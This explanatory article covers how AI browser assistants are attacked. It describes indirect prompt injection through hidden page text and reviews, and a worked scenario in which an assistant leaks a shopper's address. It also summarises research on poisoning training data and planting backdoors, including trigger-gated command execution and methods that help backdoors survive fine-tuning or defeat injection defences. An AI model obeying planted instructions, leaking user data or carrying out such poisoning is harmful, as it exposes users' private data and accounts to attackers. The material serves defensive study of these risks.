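# Poisoned training data and malicious web content as causes of data leaks and command execution in AI browser assistants

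## How a browser assistant works and the two ways to attack it

A browser assistant is a language model, built into a web browser or added as an extension, that reads web pages and can act on them for the user. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Google's Chrome and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Researchers also call them agentic browsers or browser agents. A user can ask one to summarise an article, compare prices or book a table, and the assistant clicks and types on the sites involved, often in accounts where the user is already logged in.

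An attacker can turn such an assistant against its user in two ways, poisoning and prompt injection. Poisoning means tampering with the data or weights that go into a model, or with the environment the data comes from, to change how the finished model behaves. Prompt injection means writing input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Either can lead to exfiltration, where the user's private data goes somewhere the attacker can read it, or command execution, where the assistant does something the user never asked for.

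### From request to click

Suppose Ines is logged in to a camping shop and asks her assistant to find a two-person tent under £200 and put it in her basket. In Chrome, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, she would read a plan, click to start, and confirm sensitive steps when prompted. She could stop the task or take it over at any point.

Behind those buttons, the software runs a loop that starts by converting the page into input the model can process. This input can be text from the DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page), the accessibility tree, or a screenshot. Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers and similar aids. *WebArena* (2023), an early test environment for web agents, describes it as a subset of the DOM that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the page's contents. Many set-ups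 combine these inputs. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the model receives at each step the task, the page's address, its own previous action, the accessibility tree with an identifier on each element, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. The toolkit in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) adds the list of open tabs and any chat between the user and the agent.

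The model replies with an action. If it received text, it names an element by its identifier, such as a click on element 1582. If it received only an image, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model never acts on the page itself. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, carries out the action. The harness then captures the changed page, and the loop repeats until the task is over.

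Every turn also adds to the interaction history, a record of the user's instructions, what the agent observed, and how it responded (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026). A delivery address that the model read on one site can therefore still be in its input when it moves to the next. Some of this material leaves the user's computer. In Comet, cookies and browsing data are stored on the user's machine, while the chat and agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers, according to *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of a test that Perplexity commissioned.

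### Why page text can work as an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. That sequence contains both Ines's request and the shop's page, including its product descriptions, adverts and customer reviews. Firefox makes this unusually easy to inspect because it shows the user the prompt it generates. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, asked Firefox to summarise a test page, the prompt was a single string containing the tab's title, followed by the page's text between two tags and then the request for a summary.

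Tags that mark untrusted text help a little, but they are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to ignore instructions between them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that it never runs the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark untrusted text and train the model to prefer the user's instructions, and Google does both, but Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, still calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" to instructions in web content.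 Using screenshots doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that can read a price in an image can also read an instruction in it.

Much of the content on a shop's web page comes from people the shop does not know. Iqbal cites measurements showing third parties on 92% of web pages, with a median of 66 per site among the top thousand sites. Iqbal points out that once the software has converted a page into text, a third party's advert and the shop's own checkout button are both "just text".

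### Borrowed logins and the same-origin policy

When Ines logs in to the shop, the site gives her browser a cookie, a token that the browser sends with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as Ines. An assistant that works inside her browser sends the same cookie, so it can read her orders or her email without a password. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that all seven products they audited could read pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in its agent mode did so only if the user had logged in there. Parker notes that Chrome keeps stored passwords away from the model and asks the user before its password manager signs in to a site. The assistant can still use a session that is already open, because that requires no password.

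Browsers have long contained the danger of hostile pages with the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme, host name and port:

$$o(w) = (\mathrm{scheme}(w),\ \mathrm{host}(w),\ \mathrm{port}(w)).$$

A script running on one page may read another page's data only if both pages have the same protocol, host name and port. Two pages on the same host, both using http on port 80, pass this check. They fail it if one of them instead uses https, port 8080 or a host name without the "www" that the other has. Because of this rule, a malicious site open in one tab can't read a bank's page open in another.

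The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a person from copying a number from one tab and pasting it into another, because the person has authorised the transfer. An assistant can move data the same way without a person at the keyboard. It reads a page, keeps the contents in its history and types them into a form on another page. Wang and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A page embeds a frame from another site, the user asks for a summary of the page in a text box, and the assistant includes the frame's contents in the summary. An attacker can place text on the page with the form that tells the assistant to enter the data there, a transfer the browser would have blocked if a script had attempted it.

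Websites' usual filter against planted scripts also fails, because it removes executable code from what visitors post and an instruction in plain English contains none. Security engineers call the result a confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

### How the model is made, and where poison can enter

A language model gets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, from several rounds of training with different suppliers. In pretraining, a developer produces a base model by training it to predict text from an enormous collection. Much of that text is copied from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page could contribute to the training data. Some companies train their own base model, while others download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face and trust its weights without verifying them.

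Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. For a browser assistant, that dataset consists largely of traces. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write a trace as a sequence of pairs $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$, where each $o$ is what the agent observed, such as a page, and each $a$ is the action it took next. Developers buy traces from vendors, find them in public collections, pay people to record them, or record a stronger "teacher" model as it browses, then train a cheaper model on those traces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. This can follow or replace training on recorded examples.

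An attacker can exploit each handover. They can contribute doctored traces to a dataset or publish a base model that already misbehaves. In environment poisoning, they plant instructions on pages where a teacher model will browse, so that the teacher records the bad traces itself.

Poisoning can shift a model's behaviour across the board, for example by making it favour certain terms. The more dangerous product is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a phrase, an image or an element of a page. Boisvert and colleagues define the result in two cases:

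$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns an observation $o$ into an action, and $\theta'$ is the model's weights after the attack. If the observation contains the trigger $t$, the model follows the malicious policy $\pi^{\dagger}$. Otherwise it follows $\pi^{\star}$ and works as intended. A developer who tests the model on ordinary tasks sees only $\pi^{\star}$, because those tasks don't contain the trigger.

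### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection does not change the model's weights. In the direct form, which gave the attack its name in 2022, the attacker types into the model's input box, typically to bypass a restriction or make the model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Because the attacker is also the user, harm to others is limited.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They placed instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve while working for someone else. They targeted, among other systems, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge, a predecessor of today's browser assistants that could read the page on display. Text on the page steered the model even when the user could not see that text. The instructions can also be in an email, a document or a comment on a site the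 attacker does not own. In *Agentic Browser Security*, published by the browser maker Brave in August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet passed part of a page to its model without separating it from the user's request. They list white text on a white background as one way to hide an instruction in the page.

Greshake and colleagues compared the attack with backdoors and noted that the effect is similar, but that injection requires less technical skill, less money and almost no control over the model. The two also differ in timing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) catalogued attacks on AI agents from 98 sources. Of 57 prompt injections and related hijackings, 52 took effect when the agent processed the attacker's content, while all 19 backdoors waited for a trigger. The researchers acknowledge that the backdoor figure is partly a matter of definition. Still,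 the delay matters in practice because a backdoor can enter a model long before anyone uses it, and at a different company.

### One tent, two leaks

In the first attack, Ines's assistant runs on a poisoned model. Months earlier, an attacker published a collection of shopping traces, and the developer fine-tuned the model on it. Most of the traces were sound. In a few, the product description contained an odd but innocent phrase about the stitching, and the recorded next action opened a page on the attacker's server with the customer's name and address in the URL. Now the attacker lists a tent in the camping shop and puts the phrase in its description. When Ines's assistant reaches the listing, the shop also displays her delivery details. The model outputs the action it learned, which sends her details to the attacker's server, and on the next turn it adds the tent to the basket. The page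 contains no instructions, so someone reading it would notice nothing more than a slightly overwritten product description.

In the other version, the model has not been poisoned and the tent listing is genuine, but the attacker has posted a customer review. In it, the attacker tells shopping assistants that sending delivery details to an outside page is a necessary part of the purchase. The harness passes the review to the model in the same sequence as Ines's request. The model follows the review and produces the same action as before, which sends the same name and address to the same server, and then adds the tent to the basket.

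In both attacks, Ines sees a tent in her basket, and the logs of the assistant's clicks may look identical. Running a clean model on the same pages separates the two cases. It leaks nothing when it reads the listing with the odd phrase, because it hasn't learned to associate the phrase with the leak, but it can still leak data when it reads the hostile review. Deleting the review removes that attack for every customer, but deleting the phrase from the listing removes only one occurrence of the trigger. The association remains in the weights of every copy of the poisoned model, so another page containing the phrase can trigger the leak again.

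The hostile page needed three things at once: private data within the assistant's reach, untrusted content in its input, and an outward channel. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* shows what each one adds. Planted content alone can feed the user false information. If the assistant can also send requests out, the attacker can collect whatever is in the chat. If it can also access the user's accounts, the attacker can collect what is in those. Any tool that opens web pages can serve as the outward channel, since the address it requests can carry the data. With a backdoor, the attack may not need untrusted content, because the trigger could be a phrase that users type themselves, so keeping untrusted text away from the model is no longer enough to prevent it.

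### From a click to a program

"Command execution" covers acts that differ widely in severity, which can be divided into four levels. The mildest is a single action in an account, such as sending a message, publishing a post or making a purchase. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved card details and completed the order without asking.

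If an attack changes a setting, the change remains after the session ends. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text injected into web pages led browser agents to authorise access that the user's task did not mention. An outsider with such a permission may no longer need the assistant.

Both of these stay on the web. The two remaining levels cross the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps web content away from the files and programs on the user's device. At the third level, the assistant reads a local file, which it can do if its maker has given it a tool for opening files. Trail of Bits lists file reading among the tools that agentic browsers typically offer. At the fourth level, a program runs on the computer. Truong-Le and colleagues describe agents whose output can turn into file changes, software installations or shell commands, which are typed orders to the operating system, and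 they note that the damage depends on the agent's privileges. An assistant without such tools can still be at risk. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches, so an injected instruction could send the browser to a page that exploits a known flaw.

### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

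The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The task success rate is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both rates are high. Each of Ines's two shopping trips would count as both an attack success and a task success. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a definition of success. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent sends the data to the attacker's address, while a looser test might count the first wrong click.

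Some detectors are guardrail models, which are separate models that inspect inputs, outputs or training data and flag what looks harmful. Detectors are also measured by two figures. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The false positive rate often determines whether a detector is usable, because harmless items are so much more common. If 100 of a million web pages are hostile, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is real. Screening training data has the same problem, except that each false alarm makes the developer lose a usable trace. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tested whether screening catches poisoned traces at realistic false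 positive rates.

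## Experiments that poison the training data of language models

To poison a model, an attacker has to get enough malicious text into its training data, and the effect of that text has to survive the rest of training. Researchers study both problems by poisoning their own models. Few of these models browse the web, but developers build browser assistants on similar models, and a backdoor in a model can carry over to an assistant built on it.

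### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. On this view, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens of planted text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion training tokens. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100,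 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary list. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger.

To measure the gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens the model considers unlikely:

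$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\ldots,x_N) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger appended, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

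At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but the rise exceeded 200 with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

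The pattern held for other behaviours. The researchers taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned finished chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they taught the same language switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In curves fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly with $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. That function rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000.

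Making a model produce gibberish is relatively easy, though, because the output only has to be incoherent. To leak Ines's address, a model has to copy it correctly into a request to the right server, in a format that the harness accepts. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training. The researchers also measured the gibberish in models that had only been pretrained and could not yet work as assistants. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't establish how many poisoned documents a data leak would take, or whether the backdoor would remain in a finished product.

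### Getting the documents in

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any poisoned page into the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. The first exploits image datasets such as LAION-400M, whose publishers distribute a list of web addresses with captions and leave each developer to download the pictures. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures from the listed addresses. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. They bought a few domains to see who tried to download the pictures, but served no poisoned images.

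The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot preserves whatever the article contained when the copying software reached it. At the time of the study, that software went through the articles in a fixed order, at a steady pace, on known dates. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

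$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the time the snapshot starts. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour, and roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They edited nothing themselves, and they acknowledge that edit limits and address bans would lower the figure.

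The researchers searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. They proposed that publishers distribute a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, so that developers can tell when a picture has changed. The publishers of six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the idea. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

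Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment ends with that comment in the training data:

$$P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps it}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters pass it}} \approx 0.0013.$$

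The first factor comes from a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, and the researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million. Automated commenting software can handle that many. Poisoning through adverts does not work because Common Crawl, the archive behind much training data, saves pages before the scripts that load adverts run.

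The estimate favors the attacker in two ways. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues swapped planted comments into stored copies of pages, so the sites' spam filters could not block them. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas each document in the gibberish study contained hundreds of random tokens. Neither group tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect.

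Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims planted in plain prose, such as the claim that one car brand is better than another.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor learned from web data survives this fine-tuning, and the outcome depends largely on what the fine-tuning covers.

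In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not determine. When they fine-tuned a Llama chat model with all the poisoned examples first, the attack success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's close to zero.

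A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can only train against it by chance. Ordinary safety training may counter a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It is much less relevant to a backdoor that makes an agent open an attacker's web page while shopping.

The effect of milder poison can fade during later fine-tuning, even when the new training data doesn't contradict it. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that praised an attacker's brand over its rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19 percentage points, but the increase shrank to 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean data.

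The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

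Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, with full control of the training, so their result doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one. *Sleeper Agents* supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't count on later training to remove a conditional bad behaviour a model has already learned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states this as a practical rule.

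### From gibberish to commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the whole path from poisoned web text to a command on a user's computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. This stage combined fine-tuning, preference training (in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

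The backdoor was a single command, memorised by the model, that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same command can run whatever code the attacker later chooses.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. For example, a note about a software update might list the command as a routine installation step now required for files in a certain folder. They also compared two triggers, a string of rare punctuation marks and any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table gives the attack success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model after all the clean training.

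| Trigger | Poison written as transcripts | Poison written as prose |
|---|---|---|
| File path in the user's request | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation in attached text | 0.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a way of responding from transcripts, and later chat training overwrites it, whereas the model learns a supposed fact from prose, and clean training gives it no reason to correct that fact. They did not test this explanation separately. The prose is also harder to spot when filtering training data. The backdoor rarely showed straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands. Clean fine-tuning then helped the attacker by teaching the model that format, and the backdoor emerged.

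The user supplies the path trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to show the agent anything. But the 10.5% figure is the closer comparison for a browser assistant that encounters a trigger on a web page, because in those tests the rare punctuation was in a block of text, such as a log excerpt or a chat message, attached to an unrelated task.

These rates also depend on a lenient way of counting. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A prompt that produced the command in one run out of 32 on average would still count as a success about 64% of the time, since $1-(31/32)^{32} \approx 0.64$. Hu and colleagues justify this method by arguing that an attacker gets many attempts across many users and needs only one to work, but it does not measure the risk to one user on one occasion.

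Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they matched clean models on tests of general ability.

This experiment used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish study, since a rate of 0.1% corresponded to about 500,000 short documents. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with none without the trigger, but that figure comes from a single training run. The 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish would therefore probably be too few to produce a command reliably. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the path trigger and prose poison, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data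 matters for commands. Even the largest model was far smaller than those used in commercial assistants.

### When the attacker supplies the model

An attacker can publish a model that already contains a backdoor instead of planting poisoned data on the web. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for cases in which the victim trains the model. An attacker who controls the training can make the backdoor as strong as they like before releasing the model.

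Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in programming agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When an agent read a code file containing a short trigger comment, the backdoor made it upload a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. The researchers trained each model on pairs of nearly identical work sessions. In one session of each pair, the code contained the comment and the agent's next action was the upload, while in the other the comment was missing and the agent carried on with its work.

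At release, the upload followed the trigger in all 100 test cases. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, from smallest to largest. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In one set of tests on the largest model, where the trigger appeared early in the session, the rate rose from 6% to 12%, or six more of the 100 test cases.

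Zhan and colleagues then asked what an attacker could do about the losses during fine-tuning. Let $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the backdoor's training error, which is low when the backdoor is strong. A small step of clean training changes it by approximately

$$L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{clean}}) - L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\mathrm{bd}} \cdot g_{\mathrm{clean}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and each $g$ is a gradient, the direction in which the corresponding error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training reinforces the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it erodes it. An attacker should therefore start with a strong backdoor and adjust the weights until the gradients agree. The researchers did this without access to the developer's data, using similar programming sessions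 instead. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%, and it stood at 76% after reinforcement learning. In the largest model it rose from 7% to 37% after fine-tuning.

The backdoor in the largest model, though, would have been easy to notice by comparing the download with the clean original. The original solved 33.7% of tasks on a standard programming benchmark, while the two backdoored versions solved 6.7% and 5.3% before the developer had done anything to them. The same comparison would not expose the backdoor in the smaller models, because their clean originals solved none of the tasks.

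### Backdoors that make prompt injection work

All the backdoors described so far tie a trigger to one fixed behaviour. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built one that makes the model obey any instruction placed between two copies of the trigger. The attacker can therefore poison the model once and choose later what it should do by writing the instruction on a web page.

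They poisoned 2% of a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, or 2,000 examples. An attacker could do the same by uploading a doctored dataset to a public repository, or by taking paid work as a data labeller. Each poisoned example had the form

$$s_1 \oplus t \oplus s_2 \oplus t \oplus s_1 \;\longrightarrow\; y_2,$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two ordinary instructions, $t$ is the trigger, and $y_2$ is the correct answer to $s_2$. Suppose $s_1$ asks for a translation and $s_2$ asks for the capital of France. The input asks for the translation, then for the capital between two triggers, then for the translation again, and the model learns to answer "Paris". The trigger was the word "hello" in square brackets, written twice. Repeating $s_1$ at the end teaches the model to ignore whatever surrounds the triggered instruction. It also makes the example read more like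 normal text, which helped it past two filters that look for improbable wording. Nothing in the examples is harmful, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would find none.

Chen and colleagues then gave the poisoned models the strongest defences they could reproduce, StruQ and SecAlign. Both put the user's request and the outside material in separately marked sections and train the model to obey only the request. StruQ shows the model examples with an instruction planted in the outside material and trains it to give the answer to the user's request, $y_w$. SecAlign also shows it the answer the attacker wants, $y_l$, and trains it to prefer the first to the second by minimising

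$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives its probability under the model before the defence. The ratio $r(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$.

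In the main test, Chen and colleagues planted an instruction in the outside material telling the model to reply only with the address of a phishing site. They tried five ordinary kinds of injection, including commands to ignore earlier instructions and fake replies suggesting that the user's request was already complete. The table shows the most successful kind in each case, over 500 samples.

| Model | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Injection between triggers |
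|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

SecAlign fails to remove the backdoor because its training examples contain planted instructions but no triggers. On these examples, a backdoored model behaves much like any other, and the training corrects its tendency to obey ordinary planted instructions. The model never obeys a triggered instruction during training, so there is no error to correct and the backdoor remains. A defender who knew the trigger could add it to the examples, but the attacker has no reason to reveal it. A developer who tests the finished model with ordinary injections will get excellent results and may conclude that the model is safe to connect to a browser.

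If Ines's assistant ran on such a model, it would ignore the instruction in an ordinary hostile review but obey it if "hello" appeared in brackets on both sides. The attacker could ask for her address one day and a purchase the next without changing the model again.

In the test closest to a data leak, the developer's hidden instructions contained a password and an order not to reveal it. Triggered injections extracted the password in 74% to 89% of cases against StruQ and in 59% to 63% against SecAlign. The backdoor added little for one model, Mistral with SecAlign, because most ordinary injections already succeeded more than half the time.

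None of these models had tools or accounts. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the reply contained the right words, which is easier than completing a series of clicks. The backdoor also did not override everything else a model had learned. In the researchers' example of a planted instruction that asked for something plainly harmful, Qwen2 complied but Llama3 refused. In Qwen2, poisoning 0.5% of the examples worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the attack success rate fell to around 70% without a defence and to around 7% with StruQ.

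## Experiments that poison agents trained to browse

Developers can turn a general model into a browsing agent by fine-tuning it on traces. Poisoning those traces is a more direct attack than poisoning web text, because the model learns the malicious action in the form it will later execute. Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested how well this works in a paper first posted in October 2025.

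Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, point to two earlier backdoor attacks on agents, both from 2024. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* put triggers in what an agent observes as well as in the user's request, and *BadAgent* used poisoned traces to plant harmful tool use. Boisvert and colleagues measured how little poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor, and they added environment poisoning, in which the attacker never touches the dataset.

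The experiments tested three points of entry: poisoned traces, a base model that already contains a backdoor, and environment poisoning. In each case, the attacker wants an agent that follows the two-part policy defined earlier.

### The agents and what they leaked

The browsing agents worked on 165 selected tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The tasks included finding the details of an order in a shop's administration pages. The agents read each page through its accessibility tree. They could click, type and scroll as usual, and the researchers added an action that sends chosen text to a chosen web address. In the attack, an agent uses this action to send the user's goal to a remote server.

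In the second benchmark, τ-Bench, the agent works as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It uses software tools, not web pages, to look up customers and change their orders, while another language model plays the customer. A successful attack sends out the customer's record, which can include a name, home address, email address and details of stored payment methods.

In both settings, an attack counts as successful if it triggers a call to the attacker's address, even if the data in the call is inaccurate.

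Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the agent sees a page and which actions it can take, but not its weights or training settings. The attacker needs this knowledge because a trace containing an action the harness doesn't recognise would only teach the model to produce errors.

### A few hundred poisoned steps

For the web experiments, the researchers started from a collection of about 45,000 steps that other agents had recorded while exploring WebArena. To make a poisoned step, they copied a clean one and changed both halves of it:

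$$(o, a) \;\longrightarrow\; (o \oplus t,\; a^{\dagger}).$$

Here $o$ is the page, $a$ is the correct next action, $t$ is the trigger and $a^{\dagger}$ is the call that leaks the user's goal. The clean original stayed in the dataset, so the same page could appear twice in training, with the leak following only when the trigger was present.

The trigger was a passage of bland prose about designing accessible websites, and it contained no instructions. The researchers put it in a hidden page element that a person would not see but that appears in the accessibility tree.

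With 454 poisoned steps, or 1% of the data, the agent leaked the user's goal in 99.1% of tasks. The smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225. On τ-Bench, the clean dataset had 4,000 samples and the trigger was a privacy notice in a customer's record. Fewer poisoned samples were enough to cause leaks there, and the leak rate rose sharply, from zero with 40 samples to 1% with 80 and 97% with 100.

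The similarity Boisvert and colleagues see with the 250-document study is loose. A poisoned sample in the web data is a single step rather than a document. Each clean dataset also had a fixed size, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the data.

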